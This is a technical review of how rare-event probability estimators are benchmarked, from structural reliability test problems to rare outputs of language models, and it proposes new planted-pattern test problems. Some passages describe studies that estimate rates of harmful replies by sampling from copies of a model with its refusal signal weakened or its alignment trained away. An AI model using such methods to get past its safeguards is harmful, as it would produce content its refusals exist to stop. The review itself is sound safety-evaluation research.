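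Averages over repeated runs can also hide errors. On RP110, the mean estimate was nearly right, although most single runs were far too low. Pass rates hide the size of errors. In Moustapha and colleagues' ranking by function evaluations, the top strategy was within five times the lowest number of evaluations in 88% of runs. The other 12% includes both runs that only needed more evaluations and runs that missed β by more than 5%. A miss of 6% counts the same as an estimate of zero.

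The results for individual problems are more useful to an engineer. Importance sampling without a surrogate failed on four of the 20 problems, including one with four separate failure regions.

### Hooker's case for controlled experiments

*Testing Heuristics* (Hooker, 1995) argues that a contest between algorithms shows which one is faster but not why. Developers put every improvement they can think of into their entries, so the programs differ in many ways at once and nobody can tell which difference mattered. Hooker compares this to basing structural engineering on contests between whole bridges, which would allow few experiments and teach little.

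Contests also affect which problems and algorithms survive, even if everyone is honest. A test problem usually first appears in a paper that introduces an algorithm, and that paper would probably not exist if the algorithm had done badly on the problem. Once a set of problems becomes standard, algorithms that do well on it are more likely to be published than those with different strengths. Using default settings does not remove this bias, because no developer would choose defaults that do badly on the standard problems.

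Hooker's alternative is to vary one feature at a time. Hooker and Vinay did this with programs that decide whether a set of logical formulas can all be true. These programs fix one variable after another, and their speed depends on the rule for choosing the next variable. They tested two explanations of why some rules work better. One was that good rules lead to subproblems likely to have a solution, and the other was that they simplify the remaining formulas most. Hooker and Vinay kept the rest of the program the same and deliberately plain. The results contradicted the first explanation and agreed with the second. Their program was slower than some already published, so the study would have counted as no contribution by the standards of a contest.

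This approach suits reliability problems because exact answers are easy to arrange. A tester could use planes with 2, 20 or 200 inputs, failure probabilities of 10⁻³, 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁷, and either one failure region or two equal ones on opposite sides. That makes 18 combinations, and only the distance from the origin needs adjusting to give each one the right probability. For 10⁻³, a single plane lies at 3.09 and a pair at 3.29. If a method's error jumps when the second region is added while the number of inputs and the failure probability stay the same, the second region is the cause.

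Among the challenge problems, none of the eight with ten or more inputs has a failure probability above 10⁻³. If a method does worse on the problems with rarer failures, the reason could therefore be either the rarity or the number of inputs.

Experimenters can also vary the method. Moustapha and colleagues combined interchangeable parts, while Ambrosini removed components from a hybrid optimiser and found that most of its advantage came from one of them. Hooker admits that it is difficult to know which features to vary. Before Breitung's examples, few testers would have thought to vary the slope of g far from the failure boundary.

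### Remedies and their costs

Hiding the functions prevents tuning on them, but only until the organisers release them. TNO released its functions after one round, and 11 of the 20 problems in the open benchmark by Moustapha and colleagues come from its repository. BBComp kept its functions secret until 2019 and now has no competitions running. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. A BBComp entrant who found a bug during a competition could not run the program again, and TNO's entrants could not check the reference answers, one of which was too low by a factor of 18.

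A test set can stay public if its problems are varied at random. BBOB, the best-known suite for black-box optimisation, shifts its functions at random and rotates many of them, so each function has many versions. COCO's *GECCO Workshop on Real-Parameter Black-Box Optimization Benchmarking (BBOB 2019)* (2019) announces versions of the 24 BBOB functions with up to 640 variables and mentions data from more than 200 experiments.

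A reliability suite could not copy this directly. Shifting a function moves its lowest point without changing the lowest value, but it changes the failure probability. Moving the plane in RP107 from 5 to 5.1 units from the origin lowers the probability by 41%, so every shifted version would need a new reference value. Rotating a function about the origin of standard normal space, adding irrelevant inputs, or rescaling one component of a system leaves the probability unchanged.

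Rotating the test problems would show whether a method depends on the axes. Directional subset simulation, for example, divides the plane into quadrants by default, and g = 15 − |u₁u₂| has one failure region in each quadrant. Turning the function by 45 degrees would put every region across a boundary between quadrants. But rotation adds no new kind of difficulty to the set, and it does not change the value of g at the origin, so an entrant could still recognise RP24 from its value of 2.5 there.

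Instance-space analysis is a way to find those gaps. The analyst describes each problem by measurable features, such as the number of inputs, the curvature of the boundary and the number of failure regions, and uses a projection to place the problems on a map. The analyst then marks where each method does well and writes new problems for the empty areas. The table of challenge problems is a crude map with two features, the number of inputs and the failure probability. It has no problem with ten or more inputs and a probability above 10⁻³, and none with 100 or more inputs and a probability below 10⁻⁵.

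The map depends on the chosen features. RP110 has the same failure region as a system with components 4 − u₁ and 5 − u₂. Features that describe only the failure region would put the two problems at the same point, although RP110 is much harder for subset simulation. Measuring features also requires function evaluations when no formula is available. Ambrosini notes that in design optimisation these come out of the same few hundred evaluations available for the search.

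Reporting the worst result on each problem as well as the average exposes rare large errors but takes many runs. A tester needs 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs in 1% of runs. At 10,000 evaluations per run, that is about 3 million evaluations, which take seconds if the test problem is a formula but 5.7 years on one computer if it is a finite element model that needs one minute per evaluation. The worst result also tends to get worse as the number of runs grows, so a fair comparison must use the same number of runs for every method. Reporting a fixed percentile, such as the error exceeded in 5% of runs, avoids most of this problem but misses rarer large errors.

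### Why simple functions are still useful

Many of these checks are practical only on simple functions. With a one-line formula, a tester can run a method thousands of times, compare every run with an exact answer and plot where the samples fell. Hooker would accept such functions even though they are unrealistic, because a controlled experiment needs problems that isolate one feature, and realistic problems rarely do.

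Success on a simple function is weak evidence that a method will work on a real structure, but failure is stronger evidence that it won't. If a method misses half the failure probability in a problem with two inputs and straight boundaries, there is no obvious reason to expect it to do better on a bridge. The cause of a failure is also easier to find on a simple function. When subset simulation fails on RP110, for example, a short calculation shows the threshold at which it lost the main failure region. For RP202, a finite element model with 225 inputs, the repository gives two reference figures, so anyone whose result disagrees with the reference must first find out which figure is right.

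## Test collections for rare outputs of neural networks

No formula gives the probability that a neural network produces a particular rare output, but a small network runs fast enough that a tester can make billions of draws and use the observed frequency as a reference probability. In 2019, Webb and colleagues applied splitting to image classifiers in *A statistical approach to assessing neural network robustness*. Pixel values are continuous, so a Markov chain can change an image in small steps, as it can with the inputs of a structural model. Language models are harder to explore this way because their inputs are tokens (words or word pieces), and replacing one token can change the output completely.

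### The Wu and Hilton testbed

Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) built a test collection for language models, described in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. A language model assigns a score, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary. In this collection, the model always outputs the token with the highest logit, so only the input is random. The task is to estimate the probability that a random input makes the model output a given target token.

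The collection has three transformers, with 1, 2 and 4 layers, and eight input distributions. One distribution produces strings of hexadecimal characters, another produces Spanish words, and another produces the phrase "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by random capitals and punctuation. Inputs are 21 to 34 tokens long, and each token is drawn independently of the others.

For each of the 24 pairs of model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, and counted how often the model output each token. For each pair, they picked 256 target tokens at random from those with reference probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Two of the hexadecimal pairs had only 159 and 135 such tokens, so the collection has 5,926 problems.

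Each method could use about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model runs per target. With that budget, crude Monte Carlo has a 48% chance of sampling a target of probability 10⁻⁵ at least once, but a 0.7% chance at 10⁻⁷.

### Two samplers and two extrapolations

Both of Wu and Hilton's importance samplers use a form of exponential tilting. The first, ITGIS, tilts each position separately:

qᵢ(x) ∝ pᵢ(x) exp(sᵢ(x)/T),

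where pᵢ is the original distribution of the token at position i, sᵢ(x) estimates from gradients how much token x raises the target's logit, and T controls the strength of the tilt. Because the positions stay independent, ITGIS cannot favour combinations, such as inputs whose last two tokens match. The second sampler, MHIS, tilts whole inputs by the target's logit. There is no direct way to draw from the resulting distribution, so MHIS uses a Markov chain that replaces one token at a time.

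Both samplers have to find inputs that produce the target, which can be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a chosen hash, but treating the hash as a random 256-bit number gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

The other two methods extrapolate from ordinary inputs. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) records the last internal vector, from which the model computes the logits, for 65,536 inputs. It splits each vector into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part to make 4.3 billion artificial vectors. The estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the target. QLD treats the two parts as independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, it improved but still did worse than the samplers, which suggests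 that the independence assumption biases its estimates. The simplest method, Gaussian logit difference (GLD), fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest one.

### Results by model size

For a reference p and an estimate q, the loss is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the true value, and it is zero when they are equal. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions.

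| Model | Best constant guess | GLD | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

ITGIS did best on the smallest model and MHIS on the largest. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens. On the 2-layer model, the two methods' results are too close to rank, since the loss of MHIS ranged from 1.05 to 2.31 across distributions.

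Even the best method is inaccurate. Its loss of 1.48 is what a method would score if all its estimates were 3.8 times too low, or all were 11 times too high. More advanced samplers might do better. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* mentions one, twisted sequential Monte Carlo, but the researchers did not implement it because they were more interested in extrapolation.

The budget applies to each target separately, which favours the importance samplers when an analyst wants many probabilities. ITGIS needs new runs for every target, so 256 targets require 16.8 million runs, while QLD uses the same 65,536 runs for all of them. Crude Monte Carlo can also reuse its draws across targets. With 16.8 million draws, its relative error would be about 8% for a target of probability 10⁻⁵ and 24% at 10⁻⁶, much lower than any of the four methods typically achieves. The importance samplers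 have a clear advantage only for the rarer targets, or when an analyst wants only a few probabilities.

### How accurate the references are

The reference probabilities come from crude Monte Carlo, so their relative error follows from the expected number of hits.

| True probability | Expected hits in 2³² draws | Relative error of the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 42,950 | 0.5% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4,295 | 1.5% |
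| 10⁻⁷ | 429 | 4.8% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 43 | 15% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.3 | 48% |

These errors have little effect on the comparison. For a perfect estimator, noise in the reference adds a loss of about half the squared relative error. This loss is 0.12 at 10⁻⁹ and 0.01 at 10⁻⁸, whereas the best methods have average losses above 1.3. The references would, however, be too noisy to test a method that was accurate to within 10% on the rarest targets.

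Choosing the tokens by their estimated probabilities introduces a second error. Four hits in 2³² draws give an estimate of 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is too low to qualify, so a token needs at least five. A token whose true probability is exactly 10⁻⁹ gets five or more hits 43% of the time, and when it does, its reference probability is 45% too high on average.

Whether this biases the whole collection depends on how many rarer tokens there are. Tokens with exactly five hits include rare ones that came up more often than expected and more common ones that came up less often than expected. If the tokens' probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the references are right on average. If each tenfold drop in probability brought ten times as many tokens, a reference based on five hits would be 25% too high on average.

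The tokens' probabilities seem to be spread roughly evenly on a log scale, so the overall bias is probably small. Wu and Hilton report the squared error in ln p, which for the best constant guess averages between 6.5 and 7.0 for the three models. An even spread between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ would give 7.1. Computing the reference probabilities from new draws after choosing the tokens would have removed the bias.

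### A correction that needs the answers

An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and the samplers often return zero. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton therefore replace each estimate x from ITGIS, MHIS and QLD with

ax^c + b,

and choose a, b and c to minimise the loss. GLD has a similar fitted formula. They fit the constants separately for each method and input distribution, and score each token with constants fitted to the others.

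Leaving out the token being scored limits overfitting, but the correction still uses up to 255 known answers, which an analyst with a real problem would not have. The correction can also hide large errors. A method whose estimates were always 100 times too low would get a perfect score, because setting a to 100 would correct them all. The losses in the table are therefore a poor measure of the uncorrected estimates' accuracy.

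Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, make the same objection and propose a loss that is finite at zero:

∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, for t from p to q.

The new loss is the same as Wu and Hilton's when ε = 0 and α = 2. A small positive ε makes the loss finite for an estimate of zero, and values of α above 1.5 penalise underestimates more than overestimates. The new loss removes the need for a correction, but the tester has to choose how heavily to penalise an estimate of zero. With α = 2, halving ε roughly doubles this penalty.

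Parulekar and Liu also propose a splitting method that moves the model's internal vectors instead of its text. When the loss treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat QLD on Wu and Hilton's 1-layer and 4-layer models, and the two nearly tied on the 2-layer model. Under losses that strongly penalise underestimates, QLD could do better because it tends to overestimate. The splitting method samples from a distribution fitted to the internal vectors, so a poor fit biases the estimate even with many samples.

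### Distributions held back until the end

Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four of the eight distributions and ran them on the other four only after making their final choices. They report similar results on both halves. Averages of their published losses for QLD, ITGIS and MHIS are lower on the held-back half in seven of the nine pairs of method and model. There is no sign of overfitting to the first four distributions.

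The ranking of methods is less stable. On the 2-layer model, MHIS beat ITGIS by 1.68 to 1.98 on the development half, but ITGIS won by 1.41 to 1.63 on the held-out half.

Wu and Hilton still tuned the strength of the tilt on every distribution, including the held-out ones. They used 100 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, outside the range of the test. An analyst could do the same with a real model, because crude Monte Carlo can measure such probabilities with a reasonable number of samples.

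### Random outputs from a fixed prompt

A language model usually picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to many different replies. Several studies from 2026 estimate how often these replies have some rare property. They use longer outputs and more realistic events than Wu and Hilton's testbed, but most have less accurate reference values.

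Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to a given request. A second model classifies the replies. They sample from a copy of the model in which they have weakened the internal signal associated with refusing, then reweight the replies to correct for the alteration. On five models and 313 harmful requests, they compared the estimates with the fraction of harmful replies among 10,000 sampled from the unaltered model. They report matching these reference values with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than crude Monte Carlo.

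These references are useful only down to a probability of about 10⁻³. At that probability, 10,000 replies contain ten harmful ones on average, which gives a relative error of 32%. At 10⁻⁴ the error is 100%. Angell and colleagues also exclude requests with no harmful reply among the 10,000, which leaves 56 of the 313 requests for the model Olmo-3-7B. A request with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ has a 10% chance of being kept, and if it is kept, its reference is at least ten times too high.

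Some of their estimates are far too small to check against the references. The smallest non-zero estimate in their table of examples is 5.0 × 10⁻¹². At that rate, about 200 billion ordinary samples would contain one harmful reply on average. The estimate may be right, but a sampler that missed the most likely harmful replies could return the same number.

Pernice and Aranguri use ten times as many replies per request in their forum post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026). They blend the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a copy that rarely refuses. They then measure how often the blended models comply with a harmful request, fit a straight line to the logarithm of that rate, and extend the line to the original model.

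One test of the method used requests with which the model never complied in 100 replies. The task was to separate requests with at least one compliant reply in 100,000 from those with none. The method did this as well as crude Monte Carlo while using up to 30 times fewer replies. But the score, AUROC, depends only on the order of the estimates. It would be the same if every estimate were 1,000 times too high, so it does not measure how far off a predicted probability might be.

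The comparison also slightly favours crude Monte Carlo. Pernice and Aranguri simulate its results from the same 100,000 replies that define the two groups, so the simulation can never produce a compliant reply to a request in the group with no compliant replies, whereas newly sampled replies would sometimes include one.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) studies a model with 8 million parameters, trained on children's stories. It estimates how often the model continues a fixed prompt with text that is unusually hard to read or has an unusually high or low probability. The method uses a Markov chain that repeatedly cuts the text at a random point and writes a new ending, with exponential tilting towards extreme scores. The paper compares the results with about 4 million ordinary continuations, enough for a relative error of about 50% at a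 probability of 10⁻⁶.

Further into the tail, Dorman and colleagues have no independent reference to check their estimates against. They resampled their chains to get confidence intervals, but these cannot account for kinds of text that no chain reached. They also compared estimates from half of each chain with those from the whole. In the tails, some estimates changed by nearly their own size, so the researchers trust them only to the right order of magnitude.

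### Checks at one in a billion

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, have the strongest check among these studies of random outputs. They use more than 300 events with independently estimated reference probabilities, some as low as 10⁻⁹, on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters. Their importance sampler draws from a copy of the model trained to make the event more common. When they ran Dorman and colleagues' method on the same events, it found no examples of events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

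Their score is the error, in powers of ten, that 95% of repeated runs stay within. For events below 10⁻⁷ on GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, this error averaged 1.2 powers of ten. For a typical event, one run in 20 was therefore off by more than a factor of about 16. This error is large, but crude Monte Carlo with 128 samples would almost always return zero. For one family of events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, they report that efficiency improved on crude Monte Carlo by an average factor of more than 800, including the computation spent on training.

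As on RP110, estimates can scatter widely even when their average is close to the reference probability. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) tests a method related to splitting on an event with a reference probability of 9.06 × 10⁻⁵. Two settings give average estimates that are 12% and 13% too low. The reported spread is 16% of the average for the first setting but 230% for the second, so a single estimate from the second is very unreliable.

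### Subset simulation on random prompts

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply the standard form of subset simulation to language models. They convert 200 standard normal variables into a 40-token prompt, using a second model's numerical representations of tokens. One of the rare events they study is a reply of at least 20,000 tokens, so the limit-state function is 20,000 minus the reply's length in tokens.

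Eshra and colleagues checked four cases against crude Monte Carlo, running subset simulation five times for each. All four averages fell within the 95% intervals. They limit their claims about accuracy to the range of probabilities in these checks, and none of their main estimates is below 10⁻⁴. Many prompts can produce replies of the same length. These ties can bias the estimated probability of each level, and the program does not correct for them.

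The reference probability in this problem depends on the prompt distribution as much as on the model. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, the estimated probability of a reply of at least 20,000 tokens was 0.545 when the prompts came from its own token representations and 0.0093 when they came from those of Qwen3-0.6B. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against treating their estimates as the frequency of such replies in ordinary use.

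## What carries over from engineering problems to language models

Much of the engineering approach fits a language model directly. Take a target token t and subtract its logit from the highest logit of any other token:

g(x) = max Mᵢ(x) − M_t(x), over all tokens i other than t,

where Mᵢ(x) is the logit of token i for input x. This gap is positive while another token leads and reaches zero when the target catches up, so it is a limit-state function.

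Subset simulation also needs a way to change an input slightly. If the tokens are independent, the Markov chain can pick a position at random, draw a new token from that position's original distribution, and keep the change if g stays at or below the current threshold. No other acceptance test is needed, because the new token already comes from the right distribution. ARC notes that one could adapt Webb and colleagues' splitting method for image classifiers in this way, though the adapted method would still have to find inputs that produce the target.

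The match depends on the event being a single token. A harmful reply has no logit gap, so the analyst has to invent a score for how close a reply comes to being harmful. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns such a score from labelled examples of failures and non-failures. On images of handwritten digits, its mean absolute error was 400 to 500 times lower than that of standard subset simulation, which consistently overestimated the failure probability. But the analyst needs examples of the failure before estimating how often it occurs. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* splits promising replies while the model is still writing them, which also requires a measure of progress towards the rare event.

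If a company reveals only its model's output text, g for a single token has just two values, failure and no failure. Some engineering models have the same limitation, and Vořechovský developed a method for them, but it relies on distances between continuous inputs, which tokens do not have.

### Discrete inputs and the missing design point

A tester could map tokens to standard normal space by numbering them and cutting the normal distribution into slices, one per token. The numbering is arbitrary, but it changes FORM's estimate. Suppose failure requires five particular tokens, each with probability 1/32, so that p = 32⁻⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸. If each required token gets a slice next to zero, the failure region touches the origin and FORM gives 0.5. If each gets the outermost slice, the nearest failure point is 4.17 from the origin and FORM gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. FORM's gradient search for that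 point would fail under any numbering, because g is constant within each slice.

Eshra and colleagues convert normal variables into prompts less arbitrarily, but their map still divides the normal space into flat-sided regions, each corresponding to one prompt. FORM and SORM cannot work on such a function, but subset simulation can because it only ranks points.

A design point does exist further inside the model. QLD rescales the model's internal vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, then looks for the shortest vector that produces the target. Wu and Hilton point out that if the vectors were normally distributed, this would be the most likely of the vectors that produce the target, which is the definition of a design point.

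Internal vectors are not normally distributed, and treating them as if they were can cause large errors. Parulekar and Liu ran their splitting method on 12 targets for hexadecimal inputs, fitting several distributions to the internal vectors of the 2-layer model. With a normal distribution, 92% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. That fell to 8% with the heavier-tailed distribution they adopted, and to zero with a still heavier tail. An engineer usually specifies the input distribution, but here the analyst has to guess the shape of the internal vectors' distribution in the region where there are no data. The sampler may also visit vectors that no possible input would produce.

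### No rarity parameter

Bounded relative error and logarithmic efficiency describe how an estimator behaves as an event becomes rarer, but a trained model has one fixed probability for each target, with no parameter that can be varied to make the event rarer. Comparing common targets with rare ones is a poor substitute, since the model may produce them through different mechanisms. A tester could instead measure how often the target's logit exceeds every other logit by at least c, and then raise c. This keeps the model and target fixed, but when c is above zero, the event being measured is no longer the event of interest.

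Randomly initialised networks do have a parameter to vary, their width. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows in theory and experiment that a method without sampling can be much more efficient than crude Monte Carlo when these networks are wide. The result is encouraging for methods that avoid searching for failures, but training changes a network's weights in ways the theory does not cover.

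### Cost and shared computation

Engineers count function evaluations because the structural model takes nearly all the computing time and often returns little more than the value of g. A language model with public weights provides much more information. One backward pass gives the gradient of the target's logit with respect to every input token, and one forward pass gives internal vectors that an analyst can reuse for every target.

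Even Wu and Hilton's equal budgets were only roughly equal. ITGIS and MHIS need backward passes, and MHIS ran 1.5 times its nominal 65,536 inputs because it discarded the first third. The discrepancy is much larger in Parulekar and Liu's comparison, where the splitting method used 800 to 1,000 times as many arithmetic operations per target as QLD. A count of function evaluations would rate the two methods equal, because both start from 65,536 stored internal vectors and need no more runs of the whole model. Operation counts can also be incomplete. Parulekar and Liu's count for ITGIS omits its backward passes. A fair comparison should report total arithmetic and running time, both for one target and for a few hundred.

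Sharing computation also makes the errors correlated. If QLD's stored vectors are unusual, its estimates for all 256 targets can shift in the same direction. The targets therefore provide less evidence than 256 separate engineering problems would, so a tester should calculate error bars on an average loss from the 24 pairs of model and distribution.

### Failures that nobody can find

Engineering samplers need points in the failure region and can usually reach some by moving towards lower values of g. Cryptographic hash functions such as SHA-256 are designed to prevent this kind of search. SHA-256 turns any input into 256 bits, and changing one token of the input unpredictably changes about half of those bits, so an input whose output matches the target in 200 bits is no more useful for finding a full match than any other input.

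Wu and Hilton treat the hash as random and estimate that any chosen output has probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, but this would make a poor reference probability. If inputs consist of 40 tokens with 32 equally likely values each, there are only 2²⁰⁰ inputs, and the chance that any of them produces the chosen output is about 2⁻⁵⁶. The true probability is then almost certainly zero. The estimate is reasonable for someone who cannot check every input, but it does not measure how often the output occurs.

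A shortened hash would make a better test problem. Suppose the model keeps only 25 bits of the hash and the input has ten tokens with 32 possible values each, which gives 2⁵⁰ inputs. About 2²⁵ of them should produce any given output, give or take about 5,800, so the probability is 2⁻²⁵, or 2.98 × 10⁻⁸, to within about 0.02%. Crude Monte Carlo could confirm this probability with a few billion runs, but a sampler limited to 65,536 runs would almost certainly find no input that produces the chosen output.

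### A planted pattern

The following proposed test problem has the same probability as the shortened hash but a helpful limit-state function. The input has nine independent tokens, each uniform over 32 values. The model outputs the target only if the first five tokens match a fixed pattern, so p = 32⁻⁵ = 2.98 × 10⁻⁸. The gap g starts at 5, and each match lowers it by 1.

A harder version adds a second pattern, in the last four tokens, that also produces the target. This pattern has probability 32⁻⁴ = 9.54 × 10⁻⁷, which raises the total to 9.84 × 10⁻⁷. Each of the first three matching tokens lowers this pattern's gap by only 0.1, and the fourth lowers it to zero. The model's gap is the smaller of the two patterns' gaps, which makes this a discrete problem similar to RP110.

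| Matches with the first pattern | Probability | Fraction of previous row | Second pattern's share if added |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 0.147 | 14.7% | 0.0006% |
| At least 2 | 9.17 × 10⁻³ | 6.2% | 0.01% |
| At least 3 | 2.91 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| At least 4 | 4.65 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6% | 17% |
| All 5 | 2.98 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.64% | 97% |

With one pattern, ties in g are the main obstacle for subset simulation. Among inputs with at least one match, only 6.2% have two or more, so a threshold that keeps the lowest 10% of points stays at g = 4 and the run makes no progress. The program has to move to the next value of g and multiply by the observed fraction of points that reach it. With 10,000 points per level, or about 50,000 model runs, the relative error would be about 16% if the points were independent, and larger in practice. Crude Monte Carlo with 65,536 runs has a 0.2% chance of producing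 the target even once.

The length of the pattern serves as the missing rarity parameter, since each extra token makes the target 32 times rarer. With ten tokens, p falls to 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁶, but subset simulation needs only about 2.6 times as many points per level to keep the same relative error, again assuming independent points.

With both patterns, ranking by g favours inputs that match the first and leaves the last four tokens almost random. The chance that any of the 50,000 points contains the second pattern is below 5%. At least 95% of runs would therefore estimate about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is 33 times too low. Five repeated runs would all miss the second pattern nearly 80% of the time.

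Importance sampling can make the same mistake while reporting a small relative error. Suppose a sampler like ITGIS scores each matching token by its effect on the gap, 1 for the first pattern and 0.1 for the second, and sets T to 0.25. About 11% of its draws contain the first pattern, but there is a 25% chance that any of 65,536 draws contains the second. If none does, the estimate is again about 3 × 10⁻⁸, with a reported relative error of about 1%.

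Ordinary runs would expose the error. Three million runs have a 95% chance of producing at least one target output, but the chance would be only 9% if p were 3 × 10⁻⁸. Running a small transformer that many times takes a modest amount of computing.

### Compiled and trained networks

A tester could build this model with *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The paper's main example calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. One layer marks each x, and an attention layer averages the marks. The planted pattern needs almost the same program, with marks for matching tokens and a last layer that converts the averages into the target's logit. Tracr builds such layers from straight-line pieces, so the tester can choose how steeply g falls.

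Compiled networks look very different from trained ones, which matters more for some estimators than for others. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) observe in *InterpBench* that most weights and activations in compiled networks are zero, and that these networks never store several features in overlapping directions, whereas trained networks seem to. Subset simulation with token replacements uses only the values of g, so it would behave identically on a trained network with the same gap for every input.

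Methods that extrapolate from internal vectors would be at an unfair disadvantage. In the one-pattern model, the gap has a mean of 4.84 and a standard deviation of 0.39. Fitting a normal distribution to the gap, the idea behind GLD, gives a probability of about 7 × 10⁻³⁶. QLD would do no better. Wu and Hilton calculate that QLD needs roughly p^(−1/2) samples, about 5,800 here, when its two parts contribute equally to the output. If one part alone decides the output, QLD has no advantage over crude Monte Carlo. A compiled network can keep the number of matches in a single direction, so QLD would almost always return zero. That result would be weak evidence about how QLD performs on a trained network.

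Training a network to imitate the program makes it more realistic but less exact. Gupta and colleagues trained their main models until the models matched the original program on every input in validation sets of 4,000 to 24,000. A model with an error rate of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, 4,000 times the planted probability, could still make no errors on 24,000 inputs. Many attempts fail a much weaker test. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) excluded 21 of its 30 programs because the trained networks did not reproduce the program's behaviour on held-out inputs. Lindner and colleagues compressed a compiled sorting network and found that it still sorted almost perfectly but represented one of its variables differently.

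Exhaustive enumeration avoids this trade-off by giving exact answers for any network with few enough possible inputs. With 11 values per token instead of 32, the nine-token problem has 2.4 billion inputs, and the two patterns have probabilities of 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ and 6.8 × 10⁻⁵. A tester could train a network on this problem, run it on every input and use the resulting frequency as the reference, even if the network had learned the patterns imperfectly.

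The same approach works without any planted pattern. Wu and Hilton's 2³² reference runs would be exactly enough to cover every 32-token input if each position had two equally likely values, so the reference for each target would have no sampling error. The drawback is that the input distribution would be narrow, and a target with probability 10⁻⁹ would come from only about four inputs.

Lindner and colleagues recommend treating results on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". Dorman and colleagues chose their small story model as a compromise between a solvable toy problem and a large model. A test collection requires no such compromise because it can include planted patterns, enumerated networks and ordinary trained models.

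### Which engineering practices to keep

Exact failure probabilities are worth the effort for some of the problems in a benchmark collection. Planted patterns and enumeration can supply them for short inputs and single tokens, but long replies from large models will still need reference values estimated by simulation.

Reporting error bars on reference values is the easiest practice to adopt, and it can change conclusions. When Parulekar and Liu removed targets with fewer than 20 or 50 hits in the reference sample, their splitting method no longer consistently outperformed QLD, especially on the 2-layer model.

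An estimate can also agree with a reference value more closely than the reference's own error makes plausible. Wang and colleagues estimated how often users get a model to break its safety rules, and their estimates differed from the references by 2.6% on average. The intervals around those references extend 28% to either side on average. If these are 95% intervals, even a perfect independent estimate would typically differ from the reference by about 11%. The closer agreement suggests that the estimates and references share data, so the 2.6% does not measure accuracy.

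Constructed problems make it easy to isolate one difficulty, which is hard to do with trained models because a new input distribution changes everything at once. For example, the shortened hash and the single planted pattern have the same probability and differ mainly in whether g leads towards the target.

Counterexamples are probably the most useful thing to carry over, and a tester can also make them from trained models. Multiplying all of a model's logits by a positive number that depends on the input never changes the output, but it changes which inputs have the smallest gaps. If an estimate shifts after such a change, the estimator is relying on the shape of g away from failure, which Vořechovský regards as plainly wrong.

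TNO's format of hidden functions with a query limit does not transfer well to language models. A server that returned only the value of g would exclude every method that uses gradients or internal vectors, including those that might work on a hash. If the organisers released the weights, they could not limit queries. They could instead ask entrants to submit programs and run these on hidden models with a fixed amount of computing time.

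Repeated runs take little compute on small models, but they detect only errors that vary from run to run. Parulekar and Liu ran their method and QLD five times on each of 264 targets. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance of the logarithmic error, and the rest came from differences between targets. The estimates were often wrong even though they varied little between runs. Each repeat should at least collect new internal vectors, because runs that share a stored set also share its errors.

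Results by difficulty are also worth reporting. MHIS did best on average on Wu and Hilton's 4-layer model, but its loss ranged from 0.55 on prompts that pair letters with words to 2.30 on strings of capitalised programming terms, where the best constant guess scored 2.49. The ranking of methods can also change with the rarity of the target. Parulekar and Liu's method beat QLD on all three models for targets with 50 to 200 hits in the reference sample, but QLD matched or beat it on some models for more common targets. For trained models, these groupings show where a method fails but not why. With planted patterns, a tester can group results by cause, such as the number of patterns or the strength of their logit signals.
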